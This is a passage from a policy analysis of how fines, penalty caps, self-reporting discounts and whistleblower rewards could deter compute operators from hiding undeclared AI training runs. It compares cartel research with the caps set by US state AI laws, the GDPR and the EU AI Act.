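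All of this evidence comes from cartels that the authorities found. Harrington and Wei describe a deeper problem in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration*. Many cartels collapse on their own when a member cheats or the market changes, and data on lifespans show how often cartels end, but not how many collapsed and how many were discovered. If 15% of cartels end each year and 10% would have collapsed anyway, the chance of discovery is only about 5.6%. A fine based on a 15% chance of discovery would then be little more than a third of what it should be. Many economists, including Harrington in earlier work, had treated the 15% figure as the chance of getting caught.

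Cartels could have the same lifespans whether almost all of them escape discovery or almost none do. AAI (2014), an American group that campaigns on antitrust policy, told the US Sentencing Commission that the authorities probably catch and convict no more than 25% of cartels. That may be true, but Harrington and Wei show that data on how long cartels last cannot establish it. The 25% and 15% used for the undeclared run are therefore illustrations, and the cartel research gives more reason to think they are too high than too low.

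When setting fines, Peru's competition authority, INDECOPI, divides a cartel's illegal profit by a detection probability. Galano and García Oré report that it first chose probabilities case by case, from 30% to 100%. Guidelines issued in 2013 recommended 41% to 60% for collusion. In 2017 the authority widened the range to 15% to 60%, with the figure depending on factors such as whether a member had confessed and how easily investigators could get evidence. A 2021 decree narrowed it to 26% to 54%. Galano and García Oré found no explanation of how these ranges were derived, and their own central estimate of 25% is just below the decree's minimum.

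Under that decree, the fine for the undeclared run would be about $1.1 billion at the top of the range and $2.3 billion at the bottom. A compute regulator that published a range would at least let others challenge its assumption. It would also need to revise the range as it learned how many violations it had been missing.

### Yearly rates and the chance of ever being caught

The cartel estimates give the chance of detection per year, while Becker's formula uses the chance that the regulator ever catches the violation. Boyer and colleagues call it a common mistake to divide a cartel's total profit by a one-year rate. If the yearly chance is a, the chance of detection over N years is 1 − (1 − a)^N. A cartel with a 15% chance of detection each year has an 80% chance of being detected within ten years, so dividing its ten-year profit by 15% makes the fine far too high.

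An estimate of the chance of catching a 60-day run can be too high or too low, because the chance depends on how long the evidence lasts. That chance would be tiny if the regulator could discover the run only while it was going on, but could be better than even if logs and witnesses remained available for years.

| Time in which the regulator could discover the run | Total chance at 15% a year | Fine needed |
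|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 2.6% | $22.8 billion |
| 1 year | 15% | $4 billion |
| 2 years | 28% | $2.2 billion |
| 5 years | 56% | $1.1 billion |

Requiring operators to keep complete computing records for five years could therefore deter them as much as making the fine several times larger. The table uses a constant yearly chance of being caught, although the chance falls as staff leave and memories fade. It also leaves out the interest an operator earns before paying the fine.

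A breach that lasts for years calls for a different calculation, since the operator can decide each year whether to continue. Boyer and colleagues explain that a cartel member has a reason to quit once the fine exceeds one year's excess profit divided by one year's chance of detection. If weak security saves an operator $10 million a year and the yearly chance of detection is 15%, the threshold is about $67 million. But after ten years the operator would have saved $100 million, so a $67 million fine would leave it ahead. Boyer and colleagues recommend charging the larger of the threshold and the accumulated profit.

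### What happened when regulators fined or inspected more

Formulas like Becker's assume that companies respond to the chance of a fine. The clearest evidence that they do comes from a study of 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their water pollution every month. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) compared the mills' violations before and after regulators imposed fines, allowing for differences between mills, states and years.

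In the year after a fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two thirds. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had, apparently because they concluded the regulator was serious. The reduction shrank to about 27% in the second year. Formal warnings and orders without a fine made no detectable difference, and an additional inspection had much less effect than an additional fine. The size of the fine mattered less than whether the regulator imposed one, since a fine 10% larger was associated with only about 1% fewer violations.

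These results concern punishment more than discovery. The mills reported their own violations, so regulators usually knew about them, and the uncertainty was over whether they would impose a fine, which they rarely did. Shimshack and Ward tested whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present, which would suggest that they had been hiding it at other times, and found no sign of this. Employees could go to prison for misreporting. If an operator hides a training run, the regulator has to find it before it can impose a fine. But there are so few frontier compute operators that each would surely notice a fine on another.

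An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested extra inspections at 960 heavily polluting plants, according to J-PAL's design summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The researchers randomly chose 481 plants for extra inspections and left the other 479 under the usual regime. Each plant in the first group was due at least one visit in the first quarter of the year, with a two in three chance of another in each later quarter. Inspections rose from roughly two a year to four, according to early results from 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. Inspectors cited the plants for more violations.

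Yet *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that compliance rose only slightly. The researchers attribute this to choosing plants for inspection at random. When the regulator chose, it visited half the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Random visits found fewer extreme polluters. In the researchers' model, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In their 2014 draft, they also estimated that an extra random inspection cost plants about half as much as an ordinary one, because the heaviest costs of enforcement fell on the extreme polluters.

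Doubling inspections does not necessarily double the detection probability in Becker's formula, because the regulator also needs to look in the right places. Duflo and colleagues found that Gujarat's regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting. A compute regulator with only a few licensed sites could visit all of them and would mainly have to choose which records to examine. It might also rely on private auditors, but a related experiment in Gujarat suggests that operators should not choose or pay them. 3ie reports that auditors hired by the plants tended to misreport emissions, while independent auditors were more accurate and led plants to pollute less.

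Research on ordinary crime supports Lord Shawness. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed it in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. That work concerns individuals who face arrest and prison, and many of them act on impulse or know little about the penalties. A company deciding whether to declare a training run has lawyers, forecasts and time to think, so it may behave more like Becker's calculating offender. But the employees who would hide the run are individuals too, and a fine their employer pays several years later may not worry them much.

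### What a compute regulator could observe

The probability of detection will differ greatly between breaches of a licence. An operator that refuses to admit inspectors or defies a suspension order does so openly, so detection is close to certain. The multiplier is then close to one, and a fine somewhat above the gain from the breach should be enough.

- Power use. The grid company knows how much electricity it supplies to each site. Power data can show that a site exists, how large it is and how busy it is. They do not show whether the computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions.
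- Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and electrical connections, often while construction is still under way. They show nothing of the work inside.
- Chip sales records. A handful of companies design the most advanced AI chips, so their records could tell a regulator roughly how much computing power each operator has bought. They would not show how the operator used it.
- On-site inspection. Inspectors can count equipment, read logs and question staff. They could also add up all the work the operator has declared and compare it with what the site was capable of doing. A large gap would call for an explanation, though it would not prove a violation.

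An unregistered site is probably much easier to find than an undeclared run at a licensed one. The regulator already knows the licensed site exists and expects it to use a lot of power, so only the records and the people inside can reveal what it was computing. At a site with outside customers, confidentiality agreements may also limit what the landlord can pass on.

A hidden training run is harder to find than a cartel because it has no customers who might notice a suspicious rise in prices. But a licence can give inspectors a right of entry that competition authorities do not normally have without evidence. Launching a new model may also provide evidence of a hidden run, because the regulator can ask when and where the operator trained the model and check the answer against the declarations. The regulator does not get this opportunity if the operator uses the model only internally.

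### How large a discount makes reporting worthwhile

A regulator can also learn about violations from the operators themselves, if confessing costs them less than staying silent. In Shimshack and Ward's summary, a 1994 article by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that the law can induce offenders to report themselves without much changing their incentive to obey in the first place.

The trick is to charge a company that reports about as much as it would expect to pay if it kept quiet. Let R be the payment after a confession. The operator prefers to report when R is less than pF. But if R is also less than the gain, the operator can break the rule, confess and still come out ahead. R therefore has to satisfy

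G < R < pF

Suppose the fine is $4 billion, the detection probability is 25%, and an undeclared run earned the operator $600 million. An operator that keeps quiet expects to pay $1 billion. The payment after a confession should therefore lie between $600 million and $1 billion, which means a discount of between 75% and 85%. If the detection probability were only 15%, the expected penalty would equal the gain, and no payment could lie between them. At that probability, a $6 billion fine would allow a discount of between 85% and 90%.

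A more ordinary discount would achieve little. If the $4 billion fine were halved, an operator that confessed would pay $2 billion for certain to avoid an expected fine of $1 billion. A 50% discount makes confession worthwhile only if the operator thinks its chance of being caught is above 50%, and by then an investigation may well have begun. For the same reason, the largest discounts should go only to operators that come forward before the regulator suspects anything.

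The right payment also depends on when the operator reports. If it confesses after the run has finished but before it has sold anything, it has not yet gained from the 60-day lead and the regulator could still delay the launch, so a small payment would be enough to make the violation unprofitable. If it confesses after 30 days of early sales, it has already gained $300 million. A discount that ignored timing would encourage an operator to take the whole $600 million before confessing. Harrington and Wei describe a similar pattern in cartels, where members who confess give up future profits unless the cartel has just collapsed.

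Discounts matter for another reason when the company's leaders did not know about the violation. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman argued in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that making a company pay for everything its employees do can discourage it from looking for wrongdoing, because whatever it finds may be used against it. Suppose an internal audit would raise the chance that the regulator discovers a hidden run from 15% to 40%. With a $4 billion fine, the audit adds $1 billion to the company's expected penalty, so the board would be better off not ordering one. If the company could instead report what the audit found and pay $700 million, the audit would add only $100 million, which a modest extra penalty for companies that failed to audit could offset. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already gives credit to licensees that identify their own violations.

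A discount on the fine may not persuade a company to confess if it faces other punishments. Peru began offering immunity from fines in 1996, but Galano and García Oré report that no company applied under that law, possibly because its executives could still face criminal prosecution. Peru removed the criminal penalty in 2008. The first application came in 2012, and by 2022 there had been 27. The yearly number stopped growing around 2019. In 2020 Peru restored criminal liability without protecting those who confessed, and it added that protection in 2023. An AI operator would want to know whether it could lose its licence or expose its executives to prosecution by confessing.

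Studies disagree about how much leniency programmes help to detect cartels. García-Verdugo and colleagues cite research on US cartels which concluded that these programmes make detection more likely, but Ormosi found that cooperation between European and American authorities would have raised detection more than leniency did.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

A large training run needs engineers, managers and people to operate the site, and any of them could report it. Harrington and Wei make the same point about cartels, where each extra participant might reveal the secret on purpose or by accident. Suppose 50 people know that a run was undeclared, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is about 39%. If the regulator could prove every such case, a fine of about $1.5 billion would deter the run. Doubling each person's chance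 to 2% would raise the chance of at least one report to 64% and lower the necessary fine to about $940 million.

The assumption that people act independently is optimistic, because colleagues share loyalties and each may wait for someone else to speak. Many also own shares in the company, so a large fine would cost them money, and they may fear for their careers. A reward has to outweigh these concerns. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. At those rates, an informant would receive between $240 million and $720 million from a $2.4 billion fine. That is probably more than a compute regulator needs to offer, and sums of that size could attract false accusations and so raise the risk of wrongful findings. A legislature could cap the reward and require the regulator to check each report against the site's records and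 confirm it.

Rewards also make confession more attractive to the company. If executives believe there is a 40% chance that an employee will report the run, a $4 billion fine carries an expected penalty of $1.6 billion. A discount of just over 60% would then be enough to persuade them to report it first.

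## Setting the maximum as a fixed sum or a share of turnover

If the chance of detection is 25%, a fine must be at least $2.4 billion to deter the undeclared run. A regulator can impose that much only if the legal maximum is at least as high. Some legislatures set the maximum as a fixed sum, while others set it as a percentage of the company's turnover. For a company as large as the reference operator, the two kinds of limit can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

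### Fixed caps in California, New York and Illinois

The three US states with laws on frontier AI all chose fixed sums. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Large developers face this penalty if they fail to publish a required document, make a false statement about catastrophic risk, fail to report a serious incident or break their own safety framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, but the cap does not rise for repeat violations.

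New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). Illinois adopted the same two figures in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). A version of the Illinois bill also penalises developers that skip a required independent audit (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*).

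Legislators in two of these states had considered much higher sums. New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that SB 53 also started with a maximum of $10 million.

The reference operator takes in $1 million about every five minutes. Even if detection were certain, California would have to prove more than 600 separate violations to remove the $600 million gain from the undeclared run, and New York and Illinois would each have to prove 201. At a 25% chance of detection, California would need more than 2,400 and the other two states 801 each. A prosecutor could try to count each missing document or false statement separately, but Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reads the state laws as capping total liability for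 an incident at $1 million to $3 million.

SB 53 defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that threshold and 0.001% of the reference operator's annual revenue.

A fixed cap has practical advantages because companies know the limit in advance and nobody has to argue about which subsidiary's accounts to use. A legislature could also set the cap much higher, and $5 billion would be enough to deter the undeclared run even at a 15% chance of detection. But a small licensee would then face a maximum fine larger than the value of the whole company, and would have to trust the regulator not to impose it. The legislature would also have to keep raising the cap, because the industry's revenue can double in a year.

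### Caps that grow with the company

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two caps on fines. For breaches such as poor security or record-keeping, the limit is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the basic principles, of people's rights or of a regulator's orders, it is €20 million or 4%. The reference operator could therefore be fined up to $2 billion for the first kind of breach and $4 billion for the second. The fixed sums apply only to companies with turnover below €500 million, because above that level the percentage is larger.

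The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 but kept the same basic structure. Article 99 has three levels, shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the new text:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for practices the Act bans outright
- €15 million or 3% for most other breaches
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving national authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request.

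The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. The 2026 amendments extended the lower figure to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, except when they engage in a banned practice.

A separate provision, *Article 101*, lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they break the rules intentionally or negligently. The same cap applies if they give the Commission false information or refuse it access to a model. The reference operator could be fined up to $3 billion for misleading the Commission about a model, but only $1 billion for misleading a national authority under Article 99. Article 101 applies to the model's provider, so it would not cover a company that only rented out the computers.

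The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is closer to a compute licence in that it covers data centers directly. It was not yet law at the start of December 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered Lords amendments on November 24 and that the bill was due back in the Lords on December 7. The UK government's *Enforcement* (2025) gives the planned caps as the higher of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for more serious breaches, and the higher of £10 million or 2% for less serious ones. Failing to report an incident falls in the upper band, while some failures to register fall in the lower one. A compute law that copied this would treat an unregistered site as a less serious breach, even though registration is how the regulator learns which sites to inspect.

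Singapore has gone further with a licensing law for data centers. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026. Data centers whose computing equipment needs at least 10 megawatts must have a licence covering security and recovery from disruption, and those whose equipment needs at least 3 megawatts must have a separate licence on energy efficiency. Neither licence, as Lee describes them, concerns training runs. The regulator can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore. A multinational may earn only a small part of its revenue there, so this 10% could be less than the GDPR's 4% of worldwide turnover.

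The table shows the main caps as applied to the reference operator, counting the undeclared run as one violation. The last column gives the break-even detection probability, which is the $600 million gain divided by the cap.

| Cap | Limit for the reference operator | Break-even detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | None; the gain is 600 times the cap |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, later violations | $3 million | None; the gain is 200 times the cap |
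| AI Act, 1% | $1 billion | 60% |
| Singapore, 10% of national turnover, if all the site's revenue counted | $1 billion | 60% |
| GDPR, 2% | $2 billion | 30% |
| AI Act, 3% | $3 billion | 20% |
| GDPR and UK bill, 4% of all turnover | $4 billion | 15% |
| AI Act, 7% | $7 billion | 8.6% |

A 3% cap is therefore high enough to deter the operator if the regulator catches 25% of hidden runs, but not if it catches only 15%. At 15%, the operator would break even under a 4% cap. The cartel research gives little reason to assume that the regulator would catch more than 15%.

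### Whose turnover counts

Large companies usually hold their sites through subsidiaries. If the reference operator's licensed site belonged to a subsidiary with $10 billion of turnover, a 4% cap would be $400 million based on the subsidiary's turnover and $4 billion based on the group's. Because $400 million is less than the gain from the undeclared run, a cap based on the subsidiary's turnover could let the operator keep any fine below that gain by holding the site through a small enough subsidiary.

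EU law deals with this through the idea of an undertaking, the whole economic unit, which can include the parent company and its group. The idea comes from competition law, where a parent belongs to the same undertaking as a subsidiary if it has decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct. Courts presume such influence when the parent owns all or nearly all of the subsidiary's shares.

In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the maximum fine under the GDPR depends on the worldwide turnover of the undertaking. Berlin's data protection authority had fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen about €14 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. The Court also held that the authority could fine the company without first identifying a responsible individual, provided the company had acted intentionally or negligently.

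*ILVA* (2025) concerned a Danish furniture chain that had failed to delete the data of at least 350,000 former customers. Prosecutors took account of the turnover of the group that owned the chain and asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner. A Danish court looked only at the chain and imposed 100,000 kroner. The Court of Justice held that the group's turnover determines the maximum fine. It added that authorities should consider the undertaking's real economic capacity when they choose the actual fine, so that it is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. But the group's size does not oblige them to impose a fine near the maximum.

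This rule closes the subsidiary loophole, but harder cases remain. Partners in a joint project such as Stargate might each have decisive influence over it, or only one might. An AI developer that rents a site is normally a separate undertaking from the landlord, even if it provides most of the landlord's income. A large minority investor in a developer may also fall outside the developer's undertaking. A compute law could avoid some of these disputes by requiring licence applicants to name the companies whose turnover would count.

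The UK government intends to use a narrower definition of turnover, limited to a level proportionate to the regulated services a company provides in the UK. Its policy paper leaves the details to later regulations. The turnover of other group members might also count, for instance if a parent company influenced the decision that led to the breach. If only the reference site's $10 billion counted, the 4% cap would be $400 million and could not deter the undeclared run even if detection were certain. If the site earned $1 billion from UK services, the cap would fall to $40 million.

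For hidden training runs, the undertaking rule is better than the narrower definition, because a run at one site can produce a model that the group sells worldwide, which makes local revenue a poor measure of what the violation was worth. There is a fair argument for the narrower definition, since under the undertaking rule a conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising or groceries could face a huge maximum for a breach at one small data center. But a regulator can still impose a small fine on a large group for a small breach.

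The choice of year also affects the cap. The GDPR and the AI Act both refer to the preceding financial year, which data protection authorities take to mean the year before their decision. If a company's revenue doubles every year, a 4% cap is only 2% of its revenue in the year it pays. A longer investigation raises the cap for a growing company, while a company whose business collapses before the decision faces a lower cap than when it broke the rule.

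### The European method for calculating a fine below the cap

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a common five-step method for calculating GDPR fines in *Guidelines 04/2022*. Suppose a compute regulator copied this method and the 4% cap, and applied them to the undeclared run.

1. Count the violations. The operator hid the run and also filed a false report to conceal it. Under the GDPR, when breaches arise from the same or linked operations, the total fine cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious one. The regulator therefore works within a single cap of $4 billion.
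2. Choose a starting amount. The EDPB gives a range for each degree of seriousness, as a share of the cap: up to 10% for low, 10% to 20% for medium and 20% to 100% for high. A deliberate, concealed run is surely high. The regulator picks 40%, or $1.6 billion. Smaller companies can get a large reduction here, but a company with turnover above €500 million gets none.
3. Adjust for conduct. Authorities consider matters such as earlier breaches, cooperation and any financial benefit. The guidelines set no fixed percentages. If the operator withheld logs from investigators, the regulator might add 25%, which brings the fine to $2 billion. It should not add more for the fact that the breach was deliberate, because it has already counted that in the starting amount.
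4. Check the cap. The fine is below $4 billion, so it stands.
5. Check that the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. At a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $500 million, which is $100 million less than the gain. The regulator would have to raise the fine above $2.4 billion. A fine of $2.5 billion would give an expected penalty of $625 million.

The guidelines let authorities increase a fine that is too low to deter, but they don't require anyone to estimate the probability of detection. A regulator that skipped this estimate could easily set the fine at $2 billion and believe it was severe, since it is more than three times the gain.

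The result also depends heavily on the seriousness chosen in the second step. If the regulator had classed the run as a breach of low seriousness, the starting amount would have been at most $400 million, which is less than the gain. A medium classification would have given $400 million to $800 million, which is enough to deter only if detection is nearly certain. Because every starting amount is a share of the cap, raising the cap from 3% to 4% would increase each one by a third.

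The method ties fines much more closely to company size than to the value of the violation. If Microsoft hid a run worth the same $600 million, a starting amount of 40% of its cap would be about $5.3 billion. Tying fines to size makes sense if larger companies gain more from the same breach because they can sell a new model to more customers, but it makes less sense for breaches that save any company a similar amount, such as leaving a guard post empty.

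### The antitrust alternative

Under guidelines issued in 2006, the European Commission bases fines for cartels and other competition breaches on a company's annual sales of the affected products within the European Economic Area. It multiplies up to 30% of those sales by the number of years the breach lasted. For the worst cartels, it adds an "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of the same sales, regardless of how long the cartel lasted. It then adjusts the total for the company's conduct and caps it at 10% of worldwide turnover, which would be $10 billion for the reference operator.

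If a compute regulator treated the site's $10 billion of revenue as the affected sales and chose a share of 20%, the fine for a full year would be $2 billion before any entry fee. The 2006 guidelines count any period under six months as half a year, so the 60-day run would bring a fine of $1 billion. An entry fee of 20% would add $2 billion, for a total of $3 billion, so most of the deterrence for a short violation would come from the entry fee. In more recent cases the Commission has often counted the exact period, which would reduce the part based on duration to $329 million and the total to about $2.3 billion.

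It is harder to decide which sales a hidden training run affects. If the regulator counted only sales of the resulting model, and these came to $3 billion a year, the same calculation with a duration of half a year and a 20% entry fee would give $900 million. If the company used the model only for its own research, there would be no affected sales.

The antitrust method works well for cartels because they profit by charging more for each sale, so their gain grows with both sales and time. An operator with weak security gains by saving money instead. If the reference operator saved $10 million a year for five years, the regulator would multiply $2 billion by five and get $10 billion, which is 200 times the $50 million saved and clearly disproportionate. Multiplying by years is still useful for lasting breaches, but a regulator should multiply the annual saving rather than the site's sales.

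### How large GDPR fines have been

Authorities have imposed fines far below the GDPR's 4% cap, even in their biggest cases. The table lists the largest single fines announced from 2018, when the law took effect, to the end of 2025. The last column gives each fine as a percentage of the group's worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year. ByteDance, TikTok's parent, does not publish full accounts, so its percentages are based on press reports of its revenue.

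| Company fined | Authority and year | Fine | Approximate share of group turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Ireland, 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% |
| Amazon | Luxembourg, 2021 | €746 million | 0.2% |
| TikTok | Ireland, 2025 | €530 million | 0.4% |
| Meta, for Instagram | Ireland, 2022 | €405 million | 0.3% |
| TikTok | Ireland, 2023 | €345 million | 0.4% |
| LinkedIn (owned by Microsoft) | Ireland, 2024 | €310 million | 0.1% |
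| Uber | Netherlands, 2024 | €290 million | 0.9% |

The reference operator's gain from the undeclared run equals 0.6% of its turnover. Of the seven fines, only the largest Meta fine and the Uber fine exceeded that share of the fined company's turnover, so only fines on that scale would remove the gain, even if detection were certain. None came close to the 2.4% needed at a 25% chance of detection. If fined the same percentage of turnover as Amazon, the reference operator would pay about $230 million and keep more than half its gain.

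These cases don't show that the fines were too low for the breaches. The companies may have gained much less than 0.6% of turnover, and many committed the breaches openly, so they were not hard to detect. Meta, for example, was fined €1.2 billion for transferring Europeans' data to the United States, which it had publicly defended for years. Even so, Ireland's regulator had not planned to impose a fine. The EDPB overruled it and told it to set the starting point at between 20% and 100% of the maximum. The final fine was a little over a quarter of the maximum.

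A 4% cap may therefore produce fines well below 4% of turnover. A legislature that expects its regulator to be as cautious as Europe's data protection authorities needs a higher cap, or a rule that the fine must exceed the operator's gain from the violation divided by a stated probability of detection.

No fine under the AI Act appears to have been announced by early December 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers only on August 2. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if these fail. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Four months is very little time for a large case,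 since the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company before imposing a fine.

### Companies that spend billions and sell little

A cap based on turnover can be too low for some frontier compute operators because their revenue is a poor measure of their size. If the reference site belonged to an independent company with no other business, its turnover would be $10 billion. The cap would then be $300 million under the AI Act (3%) and $400 million under the GDPR (4%), both below the $600 million gain. To remove the gain, the legislature would need a cap of 6% if detection were certain and 24% if the chance of detection were one in four. CoreWeave, with forecast revenue of about $13 billion, would have a 4% cap of roughly $520 million, also below the gain.

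The gap is even wider for a developer that has not started selling anything. Suppose such a company used an identical site only to train its own models. By Epoch AI's estimates, the site would cost about $44 billion to build and $8.5 billion a year to own and run, but the company's turnover would be close to zero. The cap would then be the fixed sum of €15 million under Article 101 or €20 million under the GDPR's upper tier, roughly the cost of owning and running the site for a day.

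Under Article 99 of the AI Act, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized firm is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, so it could be zero for a firm with no turnover. The EU's standard definition of small and medium-sized firms requires fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. A research company with 100 employees, no sales and several billion euros of investors' money could meet this definition, as long as no larger group controlled it. The rule is meant to protect small businesses from ruinous fines, but an AI developer that meets the definition can still train a very capable model.

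A developer without sales may also have more to gain from hiding a training run than an established company. Its value depends on what investors expect it to build, so a successful model could raise that value by billions before the developer had any revenue.

### Other bases for the cap

A legislature could base the maximum fine on what the company spends. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed US federal law, sorts developers partly by spending. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a "large" developer, together with its affiliates, has spent at least $1 billion on AI-related development over the preceding 36 months and has revenue above $50 million. A "very large" one has spent at least $10 billion and has revenue above $5 billion. The tiers determine which duties apply, but the penalties are fixed sums for each violation and each day.

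A compute law could set the cap as a percentage of the same measure of spending. If the developer without sales spent $8.5 billion a year on its site, its three-year total would be $25.5 billion and a 10% cap would be $2.55 billion, just above the $2.4 billion needed to deter the undeclared run at a 25% chance of detection. But the law would have to leave out the FRONTIER Act's revenue floors. Under that bill, a company that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not count as large, and the official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

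A company could also use creative accounting to lower its reported AI spending, for example by arguing that a new data center was general infrastructure rather than AI development. A company that buys $30 billion of chips in one year has spent $30 billion in cash, but may record the cost over five years in its accounts.

Capital spending is easier to verify, since a regulator can see the buildings and count the machines. Four per cent of the $44 billion cost of the reference site would be $1.76 billion, with a break-even detection probability of 34%. The cost of replacing the whole site is a steadier measure than annual capital spending, which falls sharply once a site is finished. That cost should include leased equipment, or a developer that mostly rents, like Anthropic, would have a very low cap for its size.

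California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) recounts. The bill would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. To determine which models it covered, the bill valued computing at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, according to California State Assembly's *SB 1047*.

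If the undeclared run used the whole reference site for 60 days, the computing would be worth $1.64 billion at the site's average revenue. The SB 1047 caps would be $164 million and $493 million, both less than the gain. At the $40 billion a year per gigawatt that buyers have paid on short contracts, the same computing would be worth $6.6 billion, and the caps would be $658 million and almost $2 billion. Legislators would have to specify which price applied. They would also have to set a much higher percentage, since a $2.4 billion fine would require a cap of about 146% of the computing's value at the site's average revenue.

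Under this base, a large hidden run carries a higher maximum fine than a small one, whoever owns the company. The base is hard to apply if the operator has destroyed the records of how much computing the run used. The law could then presume that the run used all the capacity the operator cannot account for, which would give operators a reason to keep good logs.

The cap could also be a multiple of the gain. Australian competition law sets the maximum at A$50 million or three times the benefit from the breach, whichever is greater. If a court cannot work out the benefit, it can use 30% of the company's turnover connected with Australia during the breach, counted over at least 12 months. For the undeclared run, three times the gain is $1.8 billion. A multiple of three makes the break-even detection probability one in three for every violation, so a regulator that caught only a quarter of hidden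 runs would need a multiple above four. However, the gain is hard to prove, and for the 60-day lead it could plausibly be anywhere from $300 million to $1.2 billion.

The next table compares these bases for three owners of the same site, assuming that each gains $600 million from the run and that its group has no other AI spending or sites.

| Basis of the cap | Reference operator | Independent company owning only the site | Developer using the site without outside sales |
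|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of turnover | $4 billion | $400 million | Fixed minimum only |
| 10% of three years' AI spending | $2.55 billion | $2.55 billion | $2.55 billion |
| 4% of the cost of replacing the site | $1.76 billion | $1.76 billion | $1.76 billion |
| 30% of the computing used, at the site's own prices | $493 million | $493 million | $493 million |
| Three times the gain | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |

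Turnover gives the highest cap for the diversified group and the lowest for the developer without sales. A law could set the cap at the highest of several measures, as the GDPR does with two. One workable version would be the highest of $100 million, 4% of the undertaking's worldwide turnover and 10% of the cost of replacing the licensed computing capacity. For a one-gigawatt site, the replacement-cost measure would be about $4.4 billion whoever owned it, with a break-even detection probability of 14%.

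Such a cap could exceed what some companies can pay. The independent site owner has a margin of only about $1.5 billion a year on Epoch AI's central cost estimate, and may already have pledged its buildings and chips to lenders. A landlord that knew nothing about a hidden run could also face the same $4.4 billion maximum as the tenant that hid it. The law should therefore apply the replacement-cost measure to whichever company controlled the computing at the time, and keep a lower cap for a landlord whose only fault was failing to check.

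## Grading violations by severity

If a regulator imposed the maximum fine for every breach, an operator that had already broken one rule would have no financial reason not to break a more important one. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence. George Stigler (1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, illustrated its absence with a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 and so may as well take $5,000.

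The same thing could happen at a computing site. Suppose the cap for the reference operator is $4.4 billion, which is 10% of the cost of replacing its site, and the regulator sets every fine at the cap. The operator has hidden a training run and faces a 25% chance of a fine, so its expected penalty is $1.1 billion. If it destroys the logs, the chance falls to 15% and the expected penalty to $660 million. The regulator can't impose a larger fine for destroying evidence, so destroying the logs cuts the operator's expected penalty by $440 million.

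A scale of fines prevents this if each step up costs the operator more than the step is worth. Let G₁, p₁ and F₁ be the gain, the detection probability and the fine for the lesser violation, and G₂, p₂ and F₂ the same for the worse one. The operator has a reason to stop at the lesser violation when

p₂F₂ − p₁F₁ > G₂ − G₁

Destroying the logs adds nothing to the gain, so the right-hand side is zero. The fine for a hidden run with destroyed logs must therefore be more than two thirds higher than the fine for a hidden run alone. If the fine for the run alone is $2.4 billion, the fine with destroyed logs must be over $4 billion.

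Grading fines by severity matters because even the maximum fine can't prevent every violation, since some begin by accident. An engineer might let a run grow past the size at which the operator has to declare it, and the company might notice only weeks later. It can then declare the run late or hide it. If the fine is $4.4 billion either way, hiding the run is the better choice for the company because it might avoid the fine altogether.

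### How the NRC ranks violations

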